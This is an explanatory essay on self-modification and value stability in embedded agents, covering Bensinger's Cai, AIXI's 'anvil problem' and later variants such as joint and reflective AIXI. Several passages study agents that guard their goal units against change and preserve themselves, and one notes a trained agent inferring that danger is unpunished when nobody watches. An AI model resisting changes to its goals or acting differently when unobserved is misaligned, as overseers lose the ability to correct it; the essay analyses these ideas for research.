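# Self-Modification and Value Stability in Embedded Agents: Can Preferences about the Physical World Replace Hand-Coded Rules about the Agent's Own Hardware?

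## The claim and the argument for it

An embedded agent is a decision-making system whose computation is a physical process inside the world it acts on. For example, a mobile robot's controller runs on chips that the robot carries, so a spilled drink, a technician or the robot's own arm can change them. Self-modification is any action by which such an agent changes its own program, beliefs, preferences or hardware. Value stability is the persistence of its preferences through the changes it makes or could prevent.

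A designer can try to keep an agent's values stable by hand-coding, which means specifying in advance what the agent should believe or prefer about each particular change to itself, such as "do not let the memory overheat". The list grows long, and the designer has to foresee every entry. In *Bridge Collapse*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, Rob Bensinger (2014) argued that much of the list may be unnecessary. If an agent understands that it is a physical thing and wants something to be true of the physical world, it already has a reason to look after the hardware it runs on.

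### Cai and the grey tiles

Bensinger makes the case with a toy agent, Cai, whose world is a cellular automaton, a grid of white, black and grey tiles. At each tick of a clock, the tiles change according to fixed laws, and each tile is affected only by its neighbours. Cai sees the tiles next to it as patches of cyan, magenta and yellow, and must work out which colour corresponds to which kind of tile. Cai's guess is a bridge hypothesis, which is a revisable hypothesis about which physical states correspond to which of the agent's own perceptions, thoughts or goals. The colours alone do not determine the answer, because the same sequence of colours may fit either a simple colour code with complicated laws for the tiles or a complicated code with simple laws. These two combinations predict different futures.

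In the simplest drawing, Cai is a single black tile at the centre of the grid. A single tile cannot reason, so a fuller drawing shows Cai as a block of tiles, with a sensor on the left, a motor on the right, and other regions that hold its hypotheses and desires. Finer patterns of tiles inside the block do the computing. Cai is therefore made of the same stuff as everything it sees, and a change of colour among its own tiles can alter its thinking or end it. Cai wants as many grey tiles as possible.

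"Wants" and "believes" are shorthand here, and decision theory gives them a precise use. A hypothesis is a candidate description of how the world works, definite enough to yield predictions. A prior is the set of probabilities that an agent gives its hypotheses before any evidence comes in; each observation then shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted it. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For Cai the obvious choice is U(w) = the number of grey tiles in world w. The expected utility of an action, on the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, where each weight is the probability that the action leads to that outcome:

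EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) · U(w), summed over the possible worlds w.

"Cai wants grey tiles" means that Cai picks the action with the highest EU under this U. It implies nothing about whether Cai is conscious.

### Alice and Everett

Whether an agent of this kind looks after itself depends on what its hypotheses can describe. Bensinger contrasts Cai with an agent that follows a much simpler and very influential picture, which Hutter (2003) calls the cybernetic agent model in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. In Bensinger's version, Alice is the agent and Everett is everything else that affects her success. Each is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes, with an input tape, an output tape and a work tape for its own calculations. They take turns, and a bit that Alice writes on her output tape appears on Everett's input tape, and vice versa.

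Suppose Alice considers four hypotheses about how Everett replies, gives each a probability of 25%, and prefers to receive 1s. She writes a 1 and gets a 1 back.

| Hypothesis about Everett | Reply to 0 | Reply to 1 | Prior | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 0% |
| Always answers 1 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 50% |
| Copies Alice | 0 | 1 | 25% | 50% |
| Reverses Alice | 1 | 0 | 25% | 0% |

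Both surviving hypotheses predict that Alice will receive a 1 if she writes a 1, so she writes 1 for ever. She has no reason to find out what would happen if she wrote a 0. With a larger set of hypotheses, she could do well against a wider range of Everetts, and theorists in this tradition look for the program that does well against the widest range. Hutter's AIXI, an uncomputable ideal agent, is the best-known result. It weights all computable environments by simplicity and maximises expected reward.

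In Hutter's formal statement, the agent's policy p computes an action y_k in cycle k from the history so far. The environment q then returns an input x_k, which consists of a reward r_k and an ordinary observation o_k. If the agent lives for m cycles, its utility from cycle k onwards is the sum r_k + … + r_m, and the best agent is the policy that maximizes the total from cycle 1. This utility expresses a sensory preference, which is a preference about the agent's inputs, whereas Cai has a world preference, which is about the state of the grid whatever its sensor reports. The definition also gives the two machines "mutually inaccessible work tapes", so neither can read or change the other's working memory.

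Everett can affect Alice only through the bits on her input tape. He can confuse her, withhold reward or send her noise, but he cannot wipe her memory, rewrite her program or force her to halt. The physical surroundings of a real computer can do all of these. In Bensinger's example, a volcano harms a robot by destroying it, not by sending unhelpful bits to its sensors. People can easily imagine a pill that erases memories, but none of Alice's hypotheses corresponds to one. Bensinger sketches two repairs. In the milder one, Everett reads each bit Alice writes and can then do anything, which may include damaging her work tape or crushing her. The more thorough repair places Alice inside Everett, as a subsystem that obeys the same laws as the rest of him.

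Bensinger calls an agent that can only think in Alice's way Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body act on each other but could each exist without the other. A Cartesian agent's hypotheses treat its own computation as separate from the world, connected to it only by inputs and outputs. An agent with a detailed map of its surroundings can still be Cartesian. Cai would be if its hypotheses covered only how the tiles change and which colours follow, because the grid would then have the same role as Everett's work tape. Such a Cai might expect to keep seeing colours after the tiles of its brain had turned into something else.

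Bensinger uses TALE-SPIN, a story-writing program from 1976, to illustrate the opposite mistake of failing to distinguish between different kinds of things. The program treated falling as one character moving another, with gravity as the character doing the moving. When an ant fell into a river and a friendly bird rescued him, the program inferred that gravity was in the river too, and that it drowned because it had no friends and couldn't swim. Alice, by contrast, separates her mind from the world so strictly that she cannot suppose her mind is part of it. The design Bensinger has in mind treats perceptions and physical states as separate types but links them with bridge hypotheses, which the agent can test and revise.

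### Alexei and Emmy

Five years later Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew the same contrast with two other figures. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and touches it only through the controller, he can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy is inside the environment she is trying to change. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic (Bensinger's "Cartesian") and list four respects in which embedded agents differ from them:

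- they lack well-defined input and output channels;
- they are smaller than their environment;
- they can reason about themselves and improve themselves;
- they consist of parts similar to the rest of the environment.

Demski and Garrabrant stress that the items on the list are entangled, so the list is not a classification. Because Emmy has parts, she can improve herself, but the world can also damage her. They then ask how Emmy can be sure that she will not alter her original goals in undesirable ways as she finds more ways to change herself. They treated that question as open, and Bensinger's argument offers a partial answer to it.

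Hutter, who invented AIXI, seems to accept the critics' description of it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe the original agent as a Cartesian dualist, whose policy nothing in the environment can overwrite, and, like the critics, compare it to a person playing a video game. The assumption is not specific to AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a clean separation of agent and environment, with well-defined channels between them, as the typical assumption of single-agent reinforcement learning.

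Some formal models are closer to Cai's situation. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) defines an environment whose own dynamics can simulate an agent within a finite portion of its states, which is very nearly a formal version of Cai's grid. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), the basic condition of embodiment is that the agent's sensors, policy and actuators form a subset of the environment's state. An agent is sensitive to a state if that state changes how any of the three works. Embodiment in this sense comes in degrees. A simulated creature may have to gather some resource to keep its eyesight sharp, while nothing in the simulated world can change the algorithm that chooses its actions. Such a creature could have good reason to care for its eyes but no reason to care for its goals.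 Cai is the extreme case because every part of it lies on the grid.

### The argument in four premises

Bensinger does not number his steps. Set out in order, the argument needs four premises.

1. The agent can represent its own computation as a physical process in the world.
2. The agent's preferences are about the state of the world.
3. The agent sees that its future actions depend on its hardware, and it judges the resulting futures by its present preferences.
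4. The agent can judge correctly what a given change to its hardware would do.

He concludes from these that the agent will protect the hardware its goals depend on and improve it where it can. The programmers need not list every possible change in advance.

For example, Cai has a bridge hypothesis that links its perceptions to its sensor, the middle-left tile of its body. In its model of itself, its actions depend on its perceptions. If the sensor fails, Cai will act on beliefs that no longer track the grid, and fewer tiles will turn grey. Cai prefers more grey tiles, so it guards the sensor, although nobody told it that sensors are valuable.

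Suppose that Cai expects to turn 100 more tiles grey with a working sensor and 20 with a broken one. A manoeuvre would gain it 5 grey tiles at once, with a one-in-ten risk of breaking the sensor. The risk lowers the expected total by 0.1 × (100 − 20) = 8 tiles, so Cai declines. At a risk of one in twenty, the expected loss is only 4 tiles and Cai goes ahead. Similarly, if a better sensor would raise the expected total from 100 to 130, Cai should be willing to give up anything short of 30 tiles to get it. The value Cai places on its sensor is thus a definite amount that follows from its goal and the facts about the sensor. A programmer who wrote "protect the sensor" by hand would have to find that amount some other way, and find it again whenever the hardware changed.

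The same reasoning extends to the goal unit, the part of the hardware that stores or computes the agent's preferences. If a pill made Cai prefer black tiles, Cai would fill the grid with black and rate the result highly by its new utility function. But Cai decides whether to take the pill by computing expected utility with its current function, which counts grey tiles, so taking the pill scores badly. Premise 3 therefore has to specify present preferences. An agent that scored each future by the preferences it would hold in that future might take the pill. Bensinger adds the case of an agent that could give itself "mad priors", wildly unreasonable starting probabilities, but refrains because it predicts from its causal model that agents with such priors stop steering the future effectively.

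The fourth premise appears in Bensinger's qualifications. Cai avoids pills that "foreseeably" change its goal unit, and it wants to go on existing provided that it believes itself better than chance at pursuing its goals. In both cases, a false belief would lead to the wrong action. An agent with excellent preferences will still take the wrong pill if it misunderstands what the pill does, and giving it more preferences would not prevent the mistake.

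A Cartesian agent cannot reason this way, because it has no hypothesis that its tape heads will stop computing if it takes them apart. Its programmers can only train or instruct it to avoid perceptions they expect to accompany danger, such as the sight of a falling anvil, so the agent is unprepared for any danger they have not thought of. Adele_L, a commenter on the essay, imagined a Cartesian AI that wants more computing power, notices a great deal of it nearby, starts to reprogram it, and so destroys itself.

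Another commenter, V_V, doubted that the distinction was fundamental. V_V pointed out that an agent on the ordinary cybernetic model can represent its own destruction as a state of the world in which its ability to gain reward is permanently compromised. V_V added that a sufficiently intelligent agent will learn a model of itself if that helps it predict its observations, just as humans start out with dualist intuitions but still learn what drugs and head injuries do. Bensinger accepted the point about destruction but replied that an agent needs to know everything useful about the physical conditions for its computations, not only when it will die.

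The reply seems right for a change like the loss of all future reward, which Alice can describe in her own terms. A pill that alters how she reasons about rewards without stopping them is harder to describe in those terms, and it is the more relevant case for value stability. V_V also states that the proposal requires an agent that can learn about itself safely. The agent cannot find out what an anvil does to it by experiment and then use that knowledge. It is therefore unclear how much of premise 1 an ordinary learner could acquire, and neither side of the exchange settled this.

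Bensinger called the discussion "highly informal" and said only that there was "some cause to think" that Cai's pattern of reasoning generalises where a Cartesian's does not. He said that writing a program that reasons this way was an open problem, as was stating formally how bridge hypotheses ought to work. The inference is fairly secure given the premises, but Cai satisfies them only because Bensinger stipulates that it does. The argument applies to real agents only as far as the premises hold for them.

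### Three meanings of "preferences over physical state"

The idea of replacing an agent's hand-coded rules with "preferences over physical state" is ambiguous. The agent may want something in the outside world, such as grey tiles. It may want its hardware intact as a means to something else. Or it may want its hardware intact as an end in itself, whatever happens to the rest of the world. Expected utility theory allows all of these. As the LessWrong reference page *utility function* points out, the theory does not specify what an agent wants, and a utility function could count undamaged sensors just as easily as grey tiles.

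Bensinger argues that Cai wants working hardware because it wants grey tiles and needs the hardware to make them. The wish for working hardware is a derived preference, one that the agent holds only because its object helps to satisfy another. He does not assume that Cai values its own body for itself. Suppose someone offers to build a machine that turns tiles grey twice as fast as Cai does, but has to use Cai's own tiles to build it. If Cai values its hardware only as a means, and trusts the machine to keep at the task, it accepts. An agent that also valued its hardware for its own sake might refuse. Cai's body consists of tiles too, so once every other tile is grey and certain to remain so, the preference that made Cai guard its hardware favours turning that hardware grey as well.

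A preference about the outside world produces the derived preference only when combined with premise 1. Adele_L asked why a Cartesian agent could not aim at making paperclips. Bensinger agreed that it could, and pointed to Alex Mennen's variant of AIXI, which has preferences about its environment. Such an agent has the right sort of goal, but it has no hypothesis on which the number of paperclips depends on the state of its own circuits, so it cannot derive a concern for those circuits from that goal.

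A designer might try to close that gap by making the agent value its hardware for its own sake. The designer would then have to specify which components count, what condition they should be in, and which changes are repairs and which are damage. That specification would be the kind of hand-coded list that Bensinger hoped to make unnecessary.

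## Whether an agent can represent damage to its own hardware

Premise 1 requires an agent that can represent its own computation as a physical process. AIXI is a good test case because Hutter defined it precisely enough for theorists to check which hypotheses it considers and how much probability it assigns to each.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

AIXI makes its predictions by Solomonoff induction, Ray Solomonoff's method for predicting the next symbol of a sequence. The hypotheses are computer programs. The method considers every program whose output begins with the symbols seen so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. For a string of bits x, the total weight is

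M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)), summed over every program p for which the output U(p) begins with x.

U is a universal machine, a fixed computer that can run any program, and l(p) is the length of p in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the string x with a 1 added to the end. Suppose only two programs fit the data, one of 10 bits that prints a 1 next and one of 13 bits that prints a 0 next. Their weights are 2^−10 and 2^−13, a ratio of 8 to 1, so the probability of a 1 is 8/9. If the next bit is a 0, the shorter program is permanently ruled out.

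The method is attractive because it has a guarantee that Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, calls dominance. If the shortest description of the true source takes K bits, the probability of a sequence under that source is at most about 2^K times its probability under Solomonoff's mixture, however long the sequence is. The predictor's total error on any computable source is therefore limited.

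AIXI adds actions. Each hypothesis is now a program that reads the agent's actions and prints its percepts (inputs) e, each with its reward r. The weight of a run of percepts is

ξ(e_1 … e_t ‖ a_1 … a_t) = Σ 2^(−l(p)), summed over every program p that prints e_1 … e_t when it reads a_1 … a_t.

The double bar separates the percepts, which the programs predict, from the actions, which they take as given. To choose its action at step t, AIXI looks ahead to the last step m of its life:

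a_t = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (r_t + … + r_m) · ξ(e_1 … e_m ‖ a_1 … a_m)

Each Σ sums over the percepts the agent might receive at one step, and each max selects the best action in response. The argmax at the front selects the first action of the best plan.

AIXI's formula contains a max for every later step, so AIXI always plans as if it will still be there at step m, with its memory intact, choosing the best available action. No evidence can change this, because the maxes are not part of any hypothesis. AIXI is also uncomputable, so it is not among the programs it considers. Hutter's computable variant, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps of computing time per cycle. AIXItl itself needs roughly t·2^l steps per cycle, so it is too slow to be one of them.

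### The anvil

Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that an agent of this kind might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. Bensinger developed the criticism in a later dialogue, *The Problem with AIXI*, in which Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, proposes a series of repairs and "Rob B" rejects them.

Suppose that a physical approximation of AIXI runs on a computer in a laboratory, with a camera and a robot arm, and has never seen an anvil land on the computer. Every hypothesis that keeps producing output predicts some percept after the anvil lands. In Bensinger's examples, an agent whose percepts have all shown the laboratory probably expects to keep seeing it, and an agent that has learned that grit on the lens blurs the picture may expect smashing the camera to clear the view. If one of these hypotheses predicts enough reward, it is rational for the agent to try dropping the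 anvil on its computer.

The obvious repair is to add programs that halt. Suppose that programs C and H have both printed exactly the percepts seen so far. After the anvil falls, C carries on printing, whereas H contains an instruction to stop, and specifying that instruction takes 20 extra bits. By Bayes' rule,

P(H | data) / P(C | data) = [P(data | H) / P(data | C)] × [P(H) / P(C)] = 1 × 2^−20.

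The first ratio is 1 because both programs fit the past data equally well. It will stay at 1 until the anvil lands, when the agent can no longer learn. The second ratio is about one in a million. If the agent stands to lose 1,000 units of future reward, a risk of that size lowers its expected reward by about 0.001 units, so even a slightly clearer view would be worth more than avoiding the risk.

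Xia replies that a Solomonoff inductor can sometimes foresee an ending. After seeing 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, one of its leading predictions should be 2, 0, 0, 0 and so on. Bensinger accepts the example but doubts that an agent's experiences before it goes over a cliff would resemble a countdown. He compares the agent to a person whom a toaster has burned and cut several times in one morning. That person has learned something about toasters but still has little reason to think that making toast will end the universe.

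One commenter disputed the comparison of program lengths, arguing that a program needs extra bits to have AIXI's experiences continue after its computer is destroyed, because it must treat that piece of the universe as an exception. For example, a program might simulate the whole laboratory and report the voltage on the wire from the camera to the computer. When the simulated anvil crushes the wire, the program reports whatever voltage remains, without needing an extra instruction. A program that keeps showing pictures of the laboratory does need one, so it is longer. Someone replied that every program to which AIXI gives significant weight already singles out that wire, because the program's output has to match AIXI's percepts. The commenter answered that choosing a wire to read is different from exempting it from physics.

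The commenter's argument seems stronger to me for an agent that already knows a good deal of physics. However, simulating the wire does not guarantee the right behaviour. If the broken circuit reads as zero reward, AIXI will avoid the anvil, but if it is stuck at the maximum reading, AIXI will seek the anvil out.

### Death as missing probability

The usual form of the criticism, that AIXI has no hypothesis on which its percepts end, is not quite correct. Some programs compute for ever without printing anything more. Because of them, M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x), and mathematicians call a probability with this defect a semimeasure. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpreted the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. For an environment ν, the chance of death at step t is

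L = 1 − Σ ν(e_t | history, a_t), summed over the possible percepts e_t.

If ν assigns the only two possible percepts probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, then L = 0.2. When no percept arrives, the agent cannot act again, because its policy is defined only for histories that end in a percept.

Martin and colleagues proved that, for an agent that maximises reward, death in this sense is equivalent to entering a permanent state in which every reward is zero. Nobody has to program that zero, and the agent needs no explicit concept of death. But the zero makes the agent's behaviour depend on where its other rewards lie relative to zero. For example, suppose an agent that knows its environment can either live for ten more steps, at 0.6 units of reward each, or die at once. Living is worth 6 and dying is worth 0, so it lives. If we subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −4 and dying is still worth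 0, so the agent chooses to die. In an ordinary decision problem, subtracting a constant from every reward would not change the agent's choice.

AIXI's self-protection, where it has any, depends on where the designer put the zero of its reward scale. Cai does not have this weakness. A world without Cai still contains some number of grey tiles, so Cai's utility function already covers it, and subtracting a constant from the utility of every world leaves Cai's ranking of its actions unchanged. The comparison supports Bensinger's view that self-protection should follow from a preference about the world.

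Martin and colleagues also found that AIXI becomes more confident that its environment is safe the longer it survives, because each new percept is evidence against hypotheses under which it would already be dead. Its estimated chance of death along the path it actually follows tends to zero, whatever the true chance, but its estimate for actions it does not take can stay high. In their words, AIXI learns that it "will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". An AIXI that starts out wary of anvils can therefore remain wary, but surviving gives one that starts out unworried no reason to become wary.

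Missing probability can represent only the agent stopping completely. If a blow scrambles the agent's memory but leaves it running, the agent still receives percepts, and the formula still takes a maximum over its actions at every later step, as if its ability to choose were intact.

### Sensors, punishments and a symbol for death

Xia suggests giving the agent more information about itself. A scanner could read the agent's transistors and print the state of each as a 0 or a 1 on the agent's input tape. The agent would gradually learn how its high-level computations correlate with its physical parts. Bensinger answers that extra percepts would not solve the problem, because AIXI could predict the scanner's output perfectly and still assume that its future actions will follow from an intact memory.

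Another suggestion is to train the agent to avoid danger. In Hutter's setup, a person rewards AIXI by pressing a button when it does well. The same person could punish it slightly whenever it lifts the anvil or approaches a volcano. Engineers could also make small, barely safe changes to its hardware, such as holding a magnet to one fuse and letting it observe its right arm slow down. An agent that is good at induction should then be able to recognise new dangers from these examples.

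Bensinger has several objections. The agent would learn to predict what its programmers think is dangerous, so it would expect no punishment from a hazard too strange for them to notice, and would not care about it. Small punishments near a cliff also leave open the possibility of a large reward at the bottom. The programmers could make the punishments climb towards a very large limit. But to outweigh that possibility, the agent would have to fear a loss about as large as all the reward it could earn in its remaining life, and this fear might dominate everything it does. The agent can also see the trainer's hand move towards the button, so it may correctly infer that cliffs are harmless when nobody is watching, and test the idea. Training against memory loss is even harder, because the agent may forget the lesson too.

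The same difficulty affects upgrades. An agent that gets a reward for each apparent improvement to its hardware learns which improvements the trainer rewards. It does not learn that a better processor would make its later actions more effective, so its intelligence contributes little to finding improvements the trainer has not thought of. This is perhaps Bensinger's most important objection for the question of hand-coding, because programmers who write no list of rules still have to supply one through individual rewards and punishments.

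Xia then proposes to start the agent's life in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if its body is destroyed. Bensinger replies that such a large false belief would be unlikely to affect only how the agent treats its body. If the agent is too frightened to test the belief, it may avoid other things too, and if it does test the belief, it will find out that it is false.

A cleaner proposal lets the programs print 0, 1 or 2, where 2 means death. The designer deletes every program that prints a 0 or 1 after a 2. Without this deletion, the agent would treat 2 like any other symbol and predict life after it. But the agent has only ever seen 0s and 1s. For every program that prints the past data and then 2s for ever, at least one shorter program prints the same data and continues with 0s and 1s. The calculation with the 20 extra bits applies again.

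Finally, Xia points out that AIXI's hypotheses include every computable reasoner, and so include a simulation of Bensinger, who understands what a falling anvil would do. AIXI could defer to that program. Bensinger answers that AIXI favors a program only if it predicts percepts better than its rivals or is shorter. For each program that reasons sensibly about physics, he expects there to be a simpler one that makes the same predictions until the anvil falls and absurd ones afterward. Containing a good reasoner doesn't help an agent unless the agent has a reasonable way of judging which reasoners are good.

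### Bridge hypotheses as an alternative

Bensinger proposes changing what a hypothesis is. In his terms, AIXI has a bridge *axiom*, a fixed rule that equates its experience at each step with whatever the environment program outputs. Because AIXI has no alternatives to this rule, it cannot consider whether its experience of a 3 corresponds to a particular pattern of bits inside the simulated world.

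An agent with bridge hypotheses would consider pairs (w, b), where w describes a physical world and its laws and b is the bridge hypothesis. Bensinger wants a prior that favours simple worlds and simple bridges, though he gives no formula. A natural way to extend Solomonoff's weighting would be

weight of (w, b) = 2^(−(l(w) + l(b))).

For Cai, w contains the laws of the tiles, and b might link the colour magenta to a black tile at the middle-left of Cai's body.

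If an anvil destroys the sensor, the bridge b has nothing left to apply to, so a simple pair predicts that perception stops. A bridge on which Cai goes on seeing without a sensor needs an extra clause. If that clause adds 20 bits, survival after the anvil becomes the one-in-a-million hypothesis. The pair can also represent partial damage, because when b links Cai's reasoning to certain tiles, a change to those tiles is a change to the reasoning.

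Such an agent could also learn about dangers it has never experienced. Bensinger cannot say in detail what an unfamiliar hallucinogen would do to him, but he can study its effects on other people and on mice and apply the results to himself, because he thinks he is the same sort of thing as they are. AIXI can model human brains just as accurately, yet it has no reason to treat the result as information about itself. Learning from what happens to others partly answers V_V's worry about learning safely, since an agent that sees an anvil crush a similar machine can infer that an anvil would crush it too, without testing this on itself.

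A commenter thought that ordinary AIXItl agents could also represent damage to their own hardware. If several were put in a room with mirrors, and each could read the others' inputs through a cable, the simplest program that accounts for all their inputs might compute every machine in the same way. If an anvil then fell on one and the rest read garbage from its cable, they would have a reason to avoid anvils. Others in the discussion had already objected that the destruction of a twin is just one more percept for the survivor, and that a complete AIXItl is too large to fit among its own hypotheses. A short program can describe the relevant behaviour of a large machine without running all of it, which weakens the size objection. Nobody in the discussion calculated whether the shared description would be the shortest.

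Nobody has done the corresponding mathematics for bridge hypotheses either. Xia objects that the proposal might be worse than AIXI, with its flaws hidden only because it is so informal, and Bensinger calls this a reasonable worry. Another commenter asked where a bridge hypothesis records that one end of the bridge is the *self*. An AIXI that holds a magnifying glass at the right distance from its camera can learn that the glass turns the picture upside down, but that rule has the same form as a rule about its own lens. If several such filters lie between the world and the percept, the hypothesis does not determine which of them belong to the agent.

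To protect itself, the agent may not need to draw that line. It needs to know that breaking a filter spoils its later decisions, and it can know this whether the filter is a lens or a magnifying glass. But to know this, it needs bridges for its decisions as well as its perceptions. A rule that connects only colours to tiles would protect Cai's sensor but not its goal unit.

### Learning about the body by watching it

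Hutter thinks the anvil problem will not matter in practice, according to a commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* who had discussed it with him. He expects an agent to form a model of itself by watching its own actions through its camera, much as a person writing can see their own hand. AIXI would look for the simplest account of what it sees itself do, and so arrive at a model of its hardware. The commenter made an exception for the part of the hardware that produces and stores the actions, which is the most important part for value stability.

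Hutter has also argued from human experience that people long believed in immaterial souls and mostly got along fine. Several commenters argued similarly. One observed that religious people wear helmets and go to hospital despite professing belief in heaven, and a parent remarked that small children would make the anvil mistake if adults did not watch them. Bensinger replied that adults do not routinely drop anvils on their heads. He also claimed that AIXI differs from people in that no amount of data or computing power could correct it.

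Another commenter offered a counterexample to that last claim. Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs in which only its next action has any effect, because a subroutine called AGENT inside the simulated world controls the robot after that. If the next action drops an anvil on AGENT, such a program predicts poor rewards from then on. AIXI's formula still has a max at each later step, but the later choices have no effect in these programs. AIXI can thus behave as though its future conduct depends on a breakable object. The commenter admitted that AGENT could only approximate AIXI, which is uncomputable, and that it was unclear how AIXI would give these programs much weight.

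This moves the disagreement from which hypotheses AIXI can represent to the probability it will assign them. Bensinger took nearly that position in a reply to a related comment. He wrote that AIXI's hypotheses include experts on AIXI, but that these seem unlikely to get a reasonable prior probability. An experience that would raise their weight before a fatal accident has yet to be found.

Cole Wyeth proposed one in 2024, after a long disagreement with Hutter that they eventually traced to a gap in the definition of AIXI. The definition specifies what the agent does after any history it could have produced itself, but not what it does "off-policy", after a history that contains actions it would not have chosen, for instance because an electrode in its processor caused them.

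Suppose AIXI chooses to move its arm left, but engineers are holding a magnet to a circuit and the arm moves right. The most natural approach is to record "right" as AIXI's action. The arm's movement then matches the recorded action, so AIXI has nothing to explain. Wyeth's version ignores the recorded actions and works out from the percepts what AIXI would have chosen. It gets "left", but the camera shows the arm moving right. Programs in which a magnet near that circuit turns "left" into "right" therefore gain weight. The shortest of these will describe the circuit's physics in general terms, and the same physics implies that an anvil dropped on the circuit would permanently disrupt AIXI's actions.

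Wyeth also proved that if a computable process corrupts this version's actions, the agent gets each sequence of percepts with the same probability as an uncorrupted AIXI would in an environment that alters its actions. It therefore handles the corruption as well as AIXI handles any other difficult environment.

The theorem requires engineers to supply the gentle tampering beforehand, so the agent still depends on them for its early education. It also covers only corruption of the agent's actions. A change to the goal unit fits if it is treated as replacing the agent's actions with another agent's, but the agent can learn from the episode only if it recovers afterwards with its old way of choosing and an accurate record of its percepts. If the damage reaches the stored percepts, the agent reconstructs its past choices from a false record.

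Wyeth also raised the problem that real machines can only approximate the best action. After an upgrade, such a machine might treat its earlier, cruder choices as corrupted and infer that more computing power prevents corruption. It would then have a reason to improve its hardware, as Bensinger hoped an embedded agent would, but Wyeth could not prove that this happens.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

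The most direct way to include the agent in its own hypotheses is to treat actions and percepts as one sequence, a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 ..., and predict all of it by Solomonoff induction. Wyeth and Hutter analysed such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. The programs it uses as hypotheses predict actions as well as percepts, so each action the agent takes is evidence about which program is correct. This makes its reasoning a form of evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good an outcome the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action.

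One very simple test environment for joint AIXI echoes back, as the reward, whatever bit the agent has just written. A person would soon see that writing 1s brings the most reward. But for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never converges on the echo rule, and the probability it assigns to the whole sequence of echoes falls to zero. AIXI's predictor cannot fail in this way, because one of its hypotheses is the echo program, which predicts every reply with certainty whatever the actions are. AIXI's mixture of hypotheses therefore always gives the echoes at least that program's prior weight.

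The sequences that cause the failure are uncomputable, and in the proof an adversary can choose them. In a real run, joint AIXI would choose its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether its policy would ever produce such a sequence, so the failure may have no practical effect.

They also found a partial fix, normalising the predictor by dividing each probability by the total so that the results add up to 1. For example, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.625 and 0.375. The normalised predictor learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the adversary picks, as long as the percepts keep coming. They suspect that this result does not extend to environments with randomness, but have not proved it.

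Normalising removes the shortfall that Martin and colleagues interpret as the probability of death, so a normalised agent assigns zero probability to its percepts ever stopping, whatever damage it suffers. Joint AIXI can still represent some damage, since some of its programs predict that its actions will become erratic after a blow to the processor. But it makes little use of these predictions when it plans, because Wyeth and Hutter define its policy as the best plan given the predicted percepts, and that plan assumes that the agent will choose well at every later step.

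### Reflective oracles and universes that contain the agent

Joint AIXI has trouble because it does not appear among its own hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant relate such difficulties to paradoxes of self-reference. If two agents each try to predict the other by simulating it, neither simulation finishes.

A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that avoids the loop. In Kusum's formulation, a machine can query the oracle about whether a machine T, after a given history, has a probability greater than p of printing a 1, and T can query the same oracle. The oracle returns yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. Suppose that T queries whether it will itself print a 1 with a probability of more than one half, then prints a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be false. But if the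 oracle returns each answer half the time, T prints a 1 with a probability of exactly one half, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random.

*Reflective Oracles* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, used reflective oracles as a foundation for game theory and noted that Solomonoff induction with such an oracle could model a predictor inside the environment it predicts. The resulting agent, reflective AIXI, has the same level of computability as its hypotheses, so it need not treat its own actions as the work of an adversary. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of it, partly because one reflective oracle is computable in the limit, so an ordinary algorithm can approximate the agent better the longer it runs.

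Kusum shows how the oracle deals with the echo. The argument compares the predictor with a hypothesis that predicts every reply with certainty and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the actions. In the reflective setting, this hypothesis belongs to the class that the predictor dominates. The identical forecasts for the actions cancel, so dominance limits the predictor's total surprise at the replies alone. If the hypothesis takes 30 bits to specify, including a fixed overhead, the total surprise is at most 30 bits. Each time the predictor gives the correct reply a probability of one half or less, the total grows by at least one bit, so this can happen at most 30 times. The bound holds even if an adversary makes the actions as irregular as possible. Kusum obtains similar guarantees for rules that involve chance, where Wyeth and Hutter had doubted that the normalised predictor would succeed.

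Reflective AIXI can therefore represent another agent like itself as part of its environment, but damage to itself is harder to represent. When a program might run forever without producing another symbol, the oracle distributes the missing probability among the possible next symbols. Hypotheses in this class never end, so the designer would need a permanent zero-reward state to stand for death. Such a state would work just as well as a hypothesis that ends, by the equivalence that Martin and colleagues proved, but the agent would still need a reason to expect the anvil to put it in that state. Wyeth and Hutter also note that the model has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself. A faster processor, for example, would be of little use to it.

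Self-AIXI, another variant that Wyeth and Hutter describe, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It looks one step ahead and picks the action with the highest value, given how it expects to act afterwards. This removes the repeated maximization over future actions from AIXI's formula. If Self-AIXI expected to act at random after a blow to its processor, it would have a straightforward reason to avoid the blow.

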